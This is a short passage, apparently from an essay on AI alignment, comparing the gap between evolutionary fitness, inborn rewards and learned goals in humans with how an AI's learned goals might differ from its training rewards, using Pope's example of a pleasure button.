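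The analogy with fitness is also less direct if the brain mostly learns from scratch, because a mismatch can then arise in two places: between fitness and the inborn rewards, and between those rewards and the goals the brain learns. The inborn rewards differ from fitness because the genome could not specify a reward for fitness itself. Engineers have an advantage here, because a person or another model can read an AI's answer and reward it for what it means.

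The learned goals can also differ from the rewards. Pope describes a button that would give someone endless pleasure but kill a member of their family. Most people would refuse to press it because they have come to love the person, not just the pleasure of their company. Engineers who chose exactly the right rewards could still face this mismatch. The mismatch might even help them if a system learned to care about people rather than its score, but they would have to find out which it had learned.
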